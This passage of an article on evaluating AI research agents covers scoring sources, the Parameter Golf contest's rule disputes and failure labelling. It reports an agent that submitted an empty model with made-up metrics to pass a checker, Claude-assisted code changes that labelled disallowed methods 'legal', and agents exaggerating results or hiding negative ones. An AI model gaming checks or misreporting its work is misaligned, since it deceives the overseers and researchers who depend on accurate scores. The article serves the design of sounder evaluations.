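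3. **An outside clock or byte count.** The evaluator measures the running time or the file size itself, and nothing the recipe prints can change the result.
4. **The evaluator's own test of the artifact on held-out data.** The evaluator has the finished model and the answers, and it computes the score with its own code.
5. **A rerun by someone else.** Another group trains from the submitted recipe on its own machines and gets the same result within the expected variation.

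Thaman gives an example of how much checking a report can differ from testing the model it describes. An agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a model and report three measures of its quality. The agent read the program that checked submissions and saw that it looked for a model file and three numbers but never loaded the model. So the agent submitted an empty file with plausible numbers. The submission passed every visible check and failed only when a grader outside the sandbox recomputed the results on hidden data.

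Not every source is available for every quantity. For training time, the best measurement available from a single run is an outside clock. If a second group repeats a run using the same scoring code, and that code counts something wrongly, the group will get the same wrong number, so it also has to check the code.

Few Parameter Golf submissions had the strongest kind of score, one verified by OpenAI. Paudel and Sheshappanavar looked for a score for each of 1,810 submissions and found a verified leaderboard score for 61. For 1,268 the score came from a data file filled in by the contestant, and for another 149 from the contestant's description or discussion of the submission. The other 332 had no usable score. OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard, but it received hundreds of submissions on some days and couldn't inspect them all by hand, so it built a bot on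 its coding agent Codex to flag suspicious ones for human review.

The numbers in the Carnegie Mellon study come from several of these sources.

| Task | Quantity | Where the number comes from | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Loss | The contest's official evaluation path | Probably the recipe's log |
| Parameter Golf | Size | The harness's count of the packed submission | Outside count |
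| NanoChat-D12 | CORE | A line in the training log | Recipe's log, protected parser |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Time | The shell script that launches the recipe | Outside clock |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Accuracy | Not specified | Unclear |

The CIFAR-10 time is the most clearly protected measurement. The script that starts the recipe writes the timings to separate files, and the program that classifies the trial reads those files, so a false time in the recipe's own output would have no effect.

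CORE, the average over 22 language tasks, is less well protected. A protected parser extracts it from the training run's log, but agents could edit the code that produces that log. The parser therefore ensures that the recorded score matches the log, but not that the log is accurate. For that, Ning and colleagues rely on an audit of the edits, which found no changes to the sensitive evaluator or parser files.

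The source of the Parameter Golf loss is less clear. Ning and colleagues write that it comes from the official evaluation path, outside the recipe. But the original contest script contains its own scoring function, which alteredchain's *Understanding train_gpt.py*, a contestant's guide to the code, also describes. The agents' best recipe changed how the model learns during evaluation, so at least part of the evaluation must run inside the file they edited. Ning and colleagues do not say whether the harness protects or replaces the function that adds up the loss and counts the bytes. If it does neither, the loss comes from the recipe's own log.

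Ning and colleagues say that the harness checks CIFAR-10 accuracy against the 0.96 requirement from outside, but they do not say which code computes the accuracy. The recipe could compute it and a parser could read the result, or a separate program could test the trained network. The difference matters because even a correctly measured time is worthless if the accuracy is false.

The claim of outside measurement is therefore well supported for time and size, but less so for loss, CORE and accuracy. None of this suggests that the agents falsified a score.

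### Time

A clock in the shell starts before the recipe does and stops after it exits, so it includes loading the libraries, compiling code for the GPU, reading the data and training. A clock inside the recipe times only the code between two lines, and an agent can shorten the measured time by moving work outside them. The inner clock can also be wrong by accident, because a program hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. If the clock stops before the GPU finishes, it misses the work still running.

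What the clock includes also determines what counts as an improvement. The original CIFAR-10 recipe tested its network after every epoch (one pass through the training images) and logged the result. One of the first gains the agents found came from skipping most of these tests. This saved time without making the network learn any faster, so it counted as an improvement only because the clock ran during tests as well as training steps.

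An earlier run can affect a later one, for example by leaving compiled code in memory that makes the later run look faster. Ning and colleagues avoid this by running each of the ten seeds (the starting numbers for a run's random choices) in a fresh Python process that loads the recipe again. The GPU worker stays on throughout, so the GPU is already warm for each run. They timed the starting recipe the same way, so its time can be compared with the trial times, but not with times from a laboratory that reuses the process or starts from a cold GPU.

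Parameter Golf and NanoChat-D12 limit time but score something else. The original Parameter Golf script, like Karpathy's, enforces its own time limit, so the harness needs a separate one. The Carnegie Mellon harness rejects a trial if training runs more than five seconds over the limit. The five seconds allow the last training step to finish. The harness allows no extra time for evaluation and also has a timeout for the whole trial.

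A time limit makes the score depend on the hardware. A faster machine completes more training steps in 600 seconds and will usually produce a better model from the same recipe. The training schedule can change too, because the contest script, as alteredchain explains, uses the time remaining to decide when to start lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). For NanoChat-D12, Ning and colleagues list the hardware, the software environment and the offline settings among the factors that affect the score, so they measured the starting recipe on their own machines. For Parameter Golf, they instead compared their trials with the public leaderboard score, so the reported gain includes the effect of any difference between their machines and the contest's.

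### Size

The hard part of measuring size is deciding which files to count. The Parameter Golf cap covers code as well as weights. According to Mintlify, the contest's simple reference model used 47,642 bytes for code and 15,815,847 for compressed weights, or 15,863,489 in total. If the cap left out the code, an agent could get around it by moving information from the weights into the script.

The evaluator has to measure a model's size after compression. Compression works by finding patterns, and the patterns in the weights depend on the training, so two models with the same number of weights can have different compressed sizes. An estimate made before the trial is not enough. This is how trial 587 could run in full and still exceed the cap.

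The score must also come from the file whose size the evaluator measured. Recipes round the model's weights to fewer bits to save space, which usually makes the model slightly worse. If a recipe reported the score of the original weights and the size of the rounded ones, the score and size would belong to different models. The contest avoids this by compressing the model, unpacking it and scoring the unpacked version.

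The size count misses anything the model can fetch from elsewhere. The contest therefore bans downloads and network calls during evaluation, and it allows access to training data at that stage only if the data fits within the cap, according to its FAQ on Mintlify. An evaluator can enforce much of this by disconnecting the network and giving the submission a file system that contains only the artifact. The unit also matters, because the cap is 16,000,000 bytes and software that defines a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes would allow 16,777,216, almost 5 percent more.

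### Loss

Bits per byte is comparable across models with different tokenizers only if the code counts bytes correctly. If it counts too many, the score improves even though the model hasn't changed.

Such errors are easy to make because the contest script adds up token lengths from a table instead of counting the bytes in the original text. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, so the script adds one byte for that space, except after special tokens that stand for no text. A new tokenizer may handle spaces differently. Suppose each token is a word with its preceding space, averaging six bytes. If the table already includes the space and the script adds it again, the count becomes seven bytes per token, and a true score of 1.05 appears as 0.90.

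In April 2026 a contestant, andrewbaggio1 (2026), reported an error of this kind in another contestant's submission. Rerunning the submission with a corrected byte count changed its score from 0.9485 to 1.1289. andrewbaggio1 attributed most of the difference to the byte count, though the rerun also used different validation data. The original score was far ahead of every verified entry, but the new one was worse than the 1.0810 of the recipe from which the Carnegie Mellon agents started.

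The contest requires anyone who changes the tokenizer to prove that the score is still correct. An evaluator can make this much easier by counting the bytes of the original text once, before launch, and always dividing by that number. It should also check that the recipe has scored all of the text. The original script skips tokens at the end that don't fill a complete sequence. The effect is tiny, but a recipe that left out difficult passages while the byte count stayed the same would get a better score.

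The loss itself can also be invalid. Converting probabilities to bits makes sense only if the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to no more than 1. Code with access to the right token could give it a probability of 0.9 every time and score only 0.15 bits per token without predicting anything. An evaluator that receives only one probability per token can't detect this. It needs the probabilities of all the alternatives to check their sum.

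Several contestants ran into a subtler form of this problem. Their submissions spread each token's probability over its bytes and then mixed it with the output of PPM-D, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time. They reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014, well below the best verified score of 1.058. In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, leon2k2k2k argues that this method does not produce real probabilities, so the scores are not real losses. The criticism includes one of leon2k2k2k's own submissions. Paudel and Sheshappanavar, who studied the contest, found that blending in simple word-sequence statistics was the only technique with a clear gain among submissions that were already competitive. Most of their scores came from the contestants, so part of that gain could reflect how contestants computed them.

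Training on test data can also cause impossibly low loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 because they suspected that the models had seen the validation text. Such a threshold catches only extreme cases. A model that had seen a small part of the text might improve from 1.08 to 1.07, a gain about as large as the one in the Carnegie Mellon study.

Even a correct calculation leaves some freedom in how to test the model. The contest's first script cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the beginning of each block with almost no context. Contestants replaced the blocks with a window that moved forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. This lowered the score by 0.032 without any change to the model, but it took 16 times as many computations. The improvement was more than three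 times the 0.0088 that the Carnegie Mellon agents achieved in 900 trials. The contest allowed such methods, but a group that wants to compare training recipes alone has to fix the evaluation method in advance or write a rule about it.

### Accuracy

The same CIFAR-10 recipe gives a slightly different accuracy each time because the starting weights and the order of the images depend on the seed, so the 0.96 requirement applies to the mean of ten runs. Assuming each run uses all 10,000 test images, a recipe needs 96,000 correct answers out of 100,000 across the ten runs. Trial 060's time of 25.1650 seconds was fast enough to set a record, but its mean accuracy of 0.95956 corresponds to 95,956 correct answers, 44 too few. Trial 070 got 96,008 right and became the best recipe of the search.

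With margins this small, rounding can decide the result. If the recipe had printed its accuracy to three decimal places and a parser had read that number, trial 060 would have appeared as 0.960 and passed. The evaluator should compare the unrounded mean with the threshold or, better, count the correct answers.

The outside evaluator also has to choose the seeds and keep every run. An agent that can pick ten seeds from a hundred can pass with a recipe whose true average accuracy is below 0.96. Dropping runs that crash has a similar effect if the settings that cause crashes also tend to produce poor networks. The time and the accuracy should come from the same ten runs. Otherwise, a recipe could train quickly in timed runs and more thoroughly in runs scored only on accuracy.

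The result would be strongest if the evaluator loaded the trained network from each run, ran it on the test images itself, and scored it against labels the recipe could never read. The original Airbench recipe isn't set up for this because it tests its own network during training, which requires the test images and labels to be in the same process. Separating training from testing would mean removing those tests from the recipe, saving the network at the end, and timing the run without the final evaluation. The starting recipe would then need a new baseline, because the timing would no longer cover the same work.

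## Writing rules that decide which results count

A correctly computed score may still not belong in the comparison. A model that has trained on the test text predicts that text well, so a protected evaluator will correctly measure a low loss. But people run the test to learn how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and this loss no longer measures that. Nobody can detect the problem from the arithmetic alone, so somebody has to write down how a model may obtain its score and then check whether it did so.

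OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest shows how hard it can be to write these rules. It ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026, and was the source of the largest task in the Carnegie Mellon study. Its limits on bytes and seconds were easy to state, but contestants and organizers argued over what a model was allowed to do with the test text during the test.

### What a program can check

A program can enforce a rule that names a quantity, a limit and a way to measure it. The contest's size and time limits are like this, and so is the minimum accuracy of 0.96 in CIFAR-10 Airbench96. Other rules depend on how a contestant arrived at a script, or on what a word such as "model" covers, and then a person has to read the code and decide. The rules below come mainly from OpenAI's official terms and from the contest FAQ, as copied in Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*

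| Subject | Rule in Parameter Golf | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Code plus compressed weights: at most 16,000,000 bytes | Count the bytes |
| Training time | At most 10 minutes on eight H100s | Outside clock |
| Evaluation time | At most 10 more minutes on the same hardware | Outside clock |
| Network | No downloads or network calls during evaluation | Disconnect the machine |
| Training data | None during evaluation, unless it fits within the size cap | Supply only the submitted files |
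| Tokenizer | Free choice, with proof that bits per byte are correct | Recount the bytes and read the code |
| Outside compute | Tuning allowed; secretly picking the best of thousands of seeds not allowed | Judgment |
| Test text | Learn from a passage only after scoring it | Judgment, with help from tests |

Hardware can greatly affect a time-limited score. In *Return to the Competition*, one of a series of articles by a contestant, Maio describes renting the same type of GPU in three regions. A machine in Japan took 216 milliseconds per training step and one in India took 91. A ten-minute run therefore completed about 2,800 steps in Japan and 6,600 in India, and the rule allowed both runs.

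The organizers wrote that there is "no perfectly clean line" on outside compute. They allowed contestants to tune settings over a series of runs and to search for better architectures, but not to run thousands of seeds and submit the luckiest without disclosing it. Honest tuning and seed-picking both produce a script with a seed in it, and the script doesn't show how many other attempts the contestant discarded. The 900 trials of the Carnegie Mellon agents look like permissible tuning by the organizers' examples, and the harness's record shows how many trials the agents submitted. Contest organizers who receive only finished scripts have to rely on contestants to report that number.

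### Score first, learn afterward

The packed file can hold a starting model that adapts to each document during evaluation, rather than the final model, as Segal explains in an online guide. This is test-time training, the stage that trial 587 changed. It works because each document has its own vocabulary and subject, so a model that has learned from the first half of a document usually predicts the second half better. It also trains the model on the test text, which would normally disqualify a result.

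The contest allowed this under what contestants called the score-first rule. Segal gives the procedure in four steps:

1. Score a passage with the current weights.
2. Record the losses, which count toward the final score.
3. Train on the same passage.
4. Move to the next passage and repeat.

When a document is split into passages A, B and C, the model scores A with the weights from the packed file and then trains on A. It scores B with the weights trained on A, trains on B, and then scores C with the weights trained on both. Training on a passage can improve only the scores of later passages, because the model can't rescore a passage after training on it.

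The order matters because bits per byte represents the length of a text that a sender compresses using the model's predictions and a receiver decodes using the same packed file. After decoding A, the receiver can train on it exactly as the sender did, get the same weights, and use them to decode B. If the sender had trained on B before encoding it, the receiver would need B to decode B, so the score would be the length of a message that nobody could decode.

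OpenAI highlighted submission 77, by the contestant samacqua, as a valid use of test-time training. The submission scores a chunk of text and then adapts to it using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It discards what it has learned at the end of each document. OpenAI still placed it among the entries that had needed careful review.

minh-stakc (2026), in *Record*, built a submission from nearly the same parts. It also adapted to each document using LoRA, but it went over the document five times. Each pass scored all the chunks again with better-adapted weights, and only the scores from the last pass counted. The average over three runs fell from 1.1266 to 0.8173 bits per byte. By the last pass, the weights had already trained on every chunk in the document. An organizer closed the submission as "equivalent to training on test".

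Within any one pass, a program like this can score each chunk before training on it, so the code may look compliant line by line. It breaks the rule by keeping the score from a later pass. If minh-stakc had reported the losses from the first pass, the entry would have been ordinary score-first training, presumably with a much smaller gain. An automatic check therefore has to confirm both that scoring comes before training and that the first score for each chunk is the one that counts.

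The same submission also had a simpler problem with its file size. Its results table listed the packed file at 17.13 MB when run on B200 GPUs, with a note that the size still needed checking on H100s. An automated size check would have rejected the entry before any organizer had to consider the order of training.

SLOT (scored-position learned output tuning) was harder to judge. It freezes the trained weights and fits a small correction to the model's output for each window of text. Maio's version fitted 1,536 numbers to the 96 tokens it was about to score, so the correction had already learned from the tokens it helped to predict. More fitting steps gave better results, from 0.8637 bits per byte with 24 steps to 0.7406 with 48 and 0.6633 with 64. The 64-step result came from a single run that Maio decided was too aggressive to submit.

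Contestants had a way to test for this without debating definitions. A prediction may depend on earlier tokens, but not on the token it predicts or on later ones. So changing one token in the test text should leave every prediction up to and including that position the same. Maio reports that SLOT had already failed a test of this kind, in which changing one target token altered predictions at other positions.

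Maio then wrote a version that fitted the correction only to text from windows already scored, and almost all of the benefit disappeared. Maio reports a remaining gain of 0.017, compared with 0.366 for ordinary SLOT. But the article's own figures suggest that the correction made the score worse, since the model scored 1.1775 with it and 1.1602 without it, and lower is better.

The Carnegie Mellon search faced the same risk. Two of its ten Parameter Golf roles were evaluation and test-time training, so some agents were assigned to edit the code that the score-first rule governs. Ning and colleagues list size, budget, crashes and accuracy as the typical grounds for rejecting a trial, but a recipe that learned from a passage before scoring it could pass on all four. Their best score of 1.0722 isn't suspicious in itself, because OpenAI verified scores as low as 1.058, while the disputed methods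 often brought scores far below 1. However, a small violation, like a small leak of test text, would not stand out in the score.

### The dispute over n-gram caches

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram cache counts which token followed each recent sequence, and when a sequence comes up again, the program mixes those counts into the model's prediction. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trace the idea to methods from 1984 and 1987. An n-gram cache suits web pages, which repeat cookie notices, menus and legal text word for word. A cache that holds only tokens already scored seems to obey the score-first rule.

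In *Record*, RoyiRa (2026) combined such caches with test-time training and reported 0.1003 bits per byte, compared with 1.1271 without the caches. The submission included a list of checks, all marked "Pass". Training took 582 seconds, and the slowest evaluation took 593.3 seconds. The largest file was 15,737,937 bytes, the caches used only earlier tokens, and the program scored each token exactly once. The organizers still disallowed the submission because its caches did not produce proper probabilities and leaked information about the test tokens.

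The probabilities can be wrong because of how the cache saves memory. A hash function assigns each sequence to a slot in a fixed-size table, and different sequences can land in the same slot, where their counts add up. To get the probability of a word, the program divides the count for the context followed by that word by the count for the context alone. Collisions can make the first count far too high, and the program doesn't detect the error because it looks up only the word that actually came next.

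Suppose a language has only four words, and after a certain context all four are equally likely. A model with no information gives each a probability of 0.25 and needs two bits per word. The cache has recorded the context 10 times, so the true counts for the four words add up to 10. But other sequences share their slots, so the counts in the table add up to 32.

| Word | Count in table | Count ÷ 10 | Bits | Count ÷ 32 | Bits |
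|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| dog | 9 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.281 | 1.83 |
| sea | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.219 | 2.19 |
| sun | 8 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| Total or average | 32 | 3.20 | 0.33 | 1.000 | 2.01 |

Dividing by 10 gives "probabilities" that add up to 3.2. Whichever word comes next, the program records about a third of a bit. If each word takes four bytes, including the space, the score is 0.08 bits per byte, compared with 0.50 for the model that gives all four words equal probability. The cache looks six times better although it has learned nothing useful. No real code could use less than one bit for each of the four words, since a single bit can distinguish only two. Dividing by 32 makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is what normalizing means, and the cache then averages 2.01 bits per word, slightly worse than the equal-probability model.

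If the total has no limit, a score can fall almost to zero. On March 27, OpenAI's *Pull requests*, the public list of submissions, included an n-gram entry that claimed 0.00000035 bits per byte, or about a third of a bit for a million bytes of text.

The organizers also objected that these caches "look ahead to the target token to mix probabilities". A program might look up only the word that came next and, if the cache contains it, raise its probability from 0.25 to 0.6. It would then be using the answer to decide how much weight to give the cache. The program never has to lower the probability of any other word to offset the increase, so if the cache contains all four words, each would get 0.6 if it were the next word, and the total would be 2.4 instead of 1.

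### From 0.3922 to 1.5134

One contestant tried to fix the normalization and got it wrong. Idan3011 (2026), in *[Closed] Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, lists eleven versions of a submission, whose score fell from 0.9393 in the eighth to 0.2722 in the tenth. Idan3011 suspected that inflated probabilities explained part of the improvement, so the eleventh version looked up the counts for all 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary, and its score rose to 0.3922. Idan3011 took the 0.12 increase as the collisions' contribution, and listed normalized probabilities among the rules the entry followed.

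The program did look up all 1,024 counts, but it then computed the probability as

p = (count for the correct token + 2q) / (count for the context + 2)

where q is the probability from the neural network. For the probabilities to add up to 1, the denominator has to be the sum of all 1,024 counts, plus 2. The mistake is the same as looking up all four counts in the example above and then dividing by 10 anyway.

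AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, corrected the denominator and reran the code on eight H100s. The model scored 1.5134 with the cache and 1.1474 without it, so the cache had made its predictions much worse. Idan3011 had found the same error and got results between about 1.23 and 1.51 after correcting it. The submission closed on the day it opened, with Idan3011's comment that "the entire n-gram gain is collision artifact".

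This was one program, and a cache with few collisions and the right denominator may still help. Paudel and Sheshappanavar list n-gram methods among the main techniques of the contest's last eight days, when the best verified score fell from 1.064 to 1.058. Together, all the techniques of that period improved the score by 0.006, far less than the drop of 1.03 that RoyiRa reported.

Even a correct cache would leave open what counts as the model. One contestant's copy of RoyiRa's phrase cache, which looks for long repeated passages, used ten tables with about four million slots each. Even at one byte per slot, they would take up about 40 million bytes, two and a half times the size cap. But the tables are empty when evaluation starts, so the size check doesn't include them. A rule could defensibly treat them as working memory or as part of the model, and someone has to choose between the two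 before a byte counter can apply the rule.

### How invalid methods spread

OpenAI reports that when a rule-breaking entry scored unusually well, other contestants' agents sometimes copied its ideas and continued with the same invalid approach. OpenAI doesn't say how often, but the threads of the closed submissions link to two examples. On March 28, a code change co-written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 added RoyiRa's phrase cache to another contestant's program and described it as "proven" and "legal". The organizer's ruling against the method appears earlier in the same thread.

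The other example dates from April 8, two weeks after the organizer had closed minh-stakc's submission. A code change co-written by Claude Opus 4.6 listed that submission's score of 0.8173 among the "top legal" open entries and was meant to use what it called the identical pattern. But it added a different method, which trained on the first half of each sequence and scored only the second half, so half of the test text never counted toward the score.

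Neither agent seems to have taken the ruling into account. This may be partly because the threads had the score in the title, often with the word "record", and the ruling in a comment further down. An agent that looks for ideas by sorting entries by score will also see the worst violations first, because seeing the answers improves a score more than anything else does.

OpenAI's triage bot left decisions to people, and an error by a community review tool shows why that is sensible. On April 11 the tool, which matches patterns in code, reported "no TTT/SLOT/n-gram-cache" in AnirudhRahul's rerun and recommended that the organizers accept it, even though the code was in a folder with "Normalized_Ngram" in its name and the rerun was a correction of someone else's claim. The review did warn that the tool could miss unusual evaluation code. OpenAI's impression was that such tools helped less experienced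 participants avoid common invalid methods.

OpenAI reproduced the entries on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each had beaten the record at the time of submission. Reproduction exposes false numbers and missing files, but someone still has to rule on whether the method is allowed. Rerunning minh-stakc's code, for example, would train on the test text again and produce about the same result, 0.8173.

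### Rulings after submission

In the article, Maio also complains as a participant about how the organizers made their rulings. Maio had reached 0.9642 using an n-gram cache and published an article about it on March 27. That same day, the organizers banned n-gram caching, including in entries already submitted. The official leaderboard hadn't changed since March 19, so contestants couldn't tell where they stood. Maio, who had been paying for GPU time and had five dollars of credit left, stopped working on the contest for six days. After new computing credits arrived, Maio spent about $80 of GPU time on SLOT, and then another contestant questioned whether SLOT was legal.

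The complaint is partly justified. The FAQ "explicitly encouraged" aggressive and creative evaluation strategies. Its answer about restrictions on evaluation covered time, sequence length and training data, but not when a model may learn from the test text or how to show that probabilities add up to 1. A contestant who relied on that answer could reasonably have thought a cache was welcome.

The organizers had good reasons too. Their case on normalization was strong, because entries that failed it never had a valid score, even if nobody had told the contestants how to check. In the FAQ, the organizers also reserved the right to disqualify runs that violated the spirit of the challenge. Under the official terms, OpenAI resolves any ambiguity "in its sole discretion", and entrants waive the right to claim the rules were ambiguous.

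Those terms establish who decides, but they don't make a late decision less disruptive. By the time of the ban, contestants had paid for runs and agents had started to build on one another's caches.

### A procedure for rules

A laboratory that runs its own agents has an easier job than a contest organizer, because it controls the harness and can pause the search. It should first state the measurement's purpose in one sentence. For Parameter Golf, the purpose might be to find the code and weights, within 16,000,000 bytes, that best predict unseen text. That is enough to decide minh-stakc's case without a special rule about repeated passes. A stated purpose also guards against overly literal readings of the rules. OpenAI's terms exclude submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", a clause presumably meant for spam. Read literally, it would also exclude work by coding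 agents, whose widespread use OpenAI welcomed.

The next step is to turn as many judgments as possible into tests. Besides counting bytes and seconds, the harness can add up the probabilities of all possible tokens at randomly chosen positions and reject a recipe if any total exceeds 1 by more than rounding error. It can also change a token in a short text and reject the recipe if any prediction at or before that position changes. Both tests take little compute compared with a full trial. They require recipes to output a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the laboratory has to make this a requirement of the task before the search begins.

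Some cases will still need a person to rule on them. The ruling should appear beside the score, where the next agent will read it, and should include the method's name, the reason and the date. Once the disputed methods in Parameter Golf had names, contestants could declare that they had avoided them. CodeSOTA's *PR #1514 · SP8192 + Muon 0.97 + Legal Score-First TTT* reproduces one such declaration that the entry scores every chunk before training on it and uses neither SLOT nor an n-gram cache. A reviewer can use declarations to decide where to look, but they are self-reports, and Idan3011's list of rules obeyed was wrong on the point that mattered.

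Contestants also need a way to learn of problems early and to dispute rulings. The *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line tasks, describes an AI judge that reviews every passing trial in a submission. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the organizers plan to publish the judge so that people can check their work before submitting it. If a tool like that had been available in March, it might have spared Maio some of the expense.

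When a ruling changes what counts, the laboratory should rescore the earlier entries under the new rule, because later results in an automated search depend on those scores. If an invalid score of 0.3922 had entered the Carnegie Mellon record as the best, the harness would not have marked any later improvement between 1.0810 and 1.0722 as "keep".

A laboratory can rescore a trial only if it has kept the trial's code, its artifact and the version of the rules that applied to it. AnirudhRahul could correct Idan3011's score by changing a denominator because the complete code was public. If rerunning everything costs too much, the laboratory can start with the current best recipe and the earlier ones it builds on, and mark the remaining scores as unchecked under the new rule.

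## Recording crashes, overruns, oversize artifacts and missed gates

Nearly half of the trials in the Carnegie Mellon study produced no result that could count. Some had a syntax error, others ran too long or produced too large a file, and most of the CIFAR-10 trials were not accurate enough. To plan its next edit, an agent needs to know why a trial failed and how far it was from passing, so the harness has to record both the rule that the trial broke and the measurement behind the verdict.

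### From submission to status

Ning and colleagues use nine status labels for submitted trials. They define each label by a condition but don't say which applies when a trial meets several conditions, so the order below follows the stages of a trial.

| Stage | Condition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The syntax check fails, or the GPU cluster does not accept the job | preflight_crash |
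| Before launch or after the run | The packed file exceeds the size cap | size_blocked |
| Training or packing | Training stops with an error and leaves no valid score, or packing fails after training | crash |
| Training | Training runs more than 5 seconds over its limit | train_budget_overrun |
| Evaluation | Evaluation takes more than 600 seconds, or the timeout for the whole trial cuts it off | eval_budget_overrun |
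| Accuracy gate (CIFAR-10 only) | Mean accuracy is below 0.96 | disqualified |
| Comparison | The run is valid but does not beat the best score so far | discard |
| Comparison | The run is valid and beats the best score so far | keep |

The ninth label, harness_abort, is for failures in the harness's own bookkeeping, which can happen at any stage.

With a 600-second limit, a run that trains for 604 seconds passes, but one that trains for 606 seconds fails. The tolerance is only for finishing the last training step, so a run that takes 601 seconds to evaluate also fails.

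A trial can get a size block before or after training. If the test packing before launch exceeds the cap, the harness stops the trial before it uses any GPU time. If the file exceeds the cap only once it contains the trained weights, the trial has already used eight H100s for up to 20 minutes. Both cases get the same label, so the recorded times are also needed to calculate how much GPU time failed trials used.

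When a CIFAR-10 trial misses the accuracy gate, the harness leaves its score blank but still gives the agents its time and accuracy. This keeps invalid recipes from appearing at the top when an agent sorts the table by speed. In Parameter Golf, agents found disallowed entries with extremely good scores at the top and copied them.

A recipe can be both too slow and too large, but its row has only one status. An agent that fixed only the labeled fault could waste another trial on the remaining fault. The row's separate fields for time and file size help prevent this.

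### Faults in the harness

If a cluster loses track of a job, the outcome contains no information about the recipe. Ning and colleagues label such trials harness_abort and leave them out of the list of recent trials that agents see. Otherwise the next agent could conclude that the idea had failed and avoid it for the rest of the search.

Their preflight_crash label covers both syntax errors and jobs that the cluster did not accept, so an agent that sees only the label may look for a mistake in code that works. A separate label for rejected jobs would be safer.

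Agents do misread such faults. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of agent software and language model on 100 tasks drawn mostly from published papers in seven scientific fields. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 read the complete files of all 800 runs and checked them against 45 failure patterns. On a sample of 50 runs, its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

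In 6.4 percent of the runs, the agent mistook an infrastructure error for a failure of its method. One agent was restoring damaged images with SwinIR, a strong pretrained model, when the program slowed down and then hung because earlier jobs the agent had killed still occupied the GPU. The agent identified this cause in its log but still concluded that the model was incompatible with the hardware. It switched to a weaker network and finished below the published result.

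A score of zero can be just as misleading. On some of their tasks, Fei and colleagues had to separate zeros caused by poor research from zeros caused by a scoring service outage or an unreadable result file. One agent did competent work on a chemistry problem but left two pairs of square brackets out of its result file, so the grader couldn't read it and gave it zero. The agent should be told that it failed to deliver a valid file and that it needs to fix line 10, because a zero alone could lead it to try another method.

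Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, tried to rule out faults in the environment before they tested any agents. They took five published papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average. These figures would not measure the agent's ability if missing libraries had caused the failures, so the researchers prepared the software in advance. They also put each withheld method back and found that the environment reproduced its published scores with small deviations. A laboratory can do the same before a search by running a recipe it knows to be legal through every check.

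The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. An agent's failure on one of those tasks may not mean its code is wrong.

Labeling harness faults separately can be abused. If a recipe could trigger the harness_abort label, an agent could hide a bad result by breaking the bookkeeping. The evaluator should therefore assign the label from the cluster's own logs, never from the recipe's output.

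### What the successes leave out

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 (4 percent) earned a "keep" and 592 (49 percent) were valid but didn't improve on the best score. The other 560 (47 percent) failed or were ineligible. Ning and colleagues don't break down the 560 by label, but they do report that 81 of them were CIFAR-10 trials that missed the accuracy gate, out of 97 trials on that task. Four of the other 16 CIFAR-10 trials were improvements.

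The other 479 came from Parameter Golf and NanoChat-D12. In Parameter Golf, the size cap was the main obstacle, especially for the agents assigned to architecture, quantization (rounding the weights to save space) and the tokenizer. NanoChat-D12 had few real crashes because pre-launch checks caught the common errors. Most of its agents produced valid runs that did not improve the score.

The 81 misses show that most attempts to speed up the CIFAR-10 recipe lost too much accuracy. Changes to the network's architecture, or to the small proxy model that the recipe uses, usually failed the gate. A report of the successes alone would describe four faster recipes and omit these failures. A researcher who saw only the final recipe, which keeps the original network, might assume that nobody had tried changing the network and repeat the same experiments.

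Leaving out the failures also hides most of the compute used. A Parameter Golf trial that uses its full time limits takes 20 minutes on eight GPUs, or about 2.7 GPU-hours, whether or not it produces a legal score. And readers need the number of attempts to judge how much luck could have contributed to the best result.

Agents don't reliably supply this information. Fei and colleagues found that the agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results in 78.1 percent of runs, making this the second most common of the 45 patterns. The Carnegie Mellon harness avoids the problem by adding a row after every submission, however the agent rates the result.

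Ning and colleagues released a row for every submitted trial, with its hypothesis, status, times and file size, but they released code only for kept trials and final recipes, and they left out the full logs. An outsider can therefore count the failures and read what each agent was attempting, but can't rerun a failed trial to check whether its label was correct.

### What to send back to the agent

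A status label is enough for counting failures, but an agent needs more detail to repair one.

| Outcome | What the agent can learn | What to return |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | The idea is still untested | The error message and line |
| Size block | The idea may work, but the file doesn't fit | Exact bytes over the cap, and the score if there is one |
| Crash | The edit doesn't work with the rest of the recipe | The deepest error line and the deepest line of the training script |
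| Overrun | The edit takes too much time in one phase | Seconds for training and evaluation separately |
| Missed gate | The speedup costs too much accuracy | Mean accuracy, shortfall and running time |
| Valid, no improvement | The edit runs but doesn't help | The score and its distance from the best |
| Harness fault | Nothing about the recipe | At most, a notice that the trial will run again |

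Times for the separate phases matter because a total can hide an overrun in one of them. A recipe that trains for 560 seconds and evaluates for 640 exceeds the evaluation limit, but its total is 1,200 seconds, the same as a legal recipe that uses 600 for each. An agent that saw only the total might shorten the training, which would not fix the overrun.

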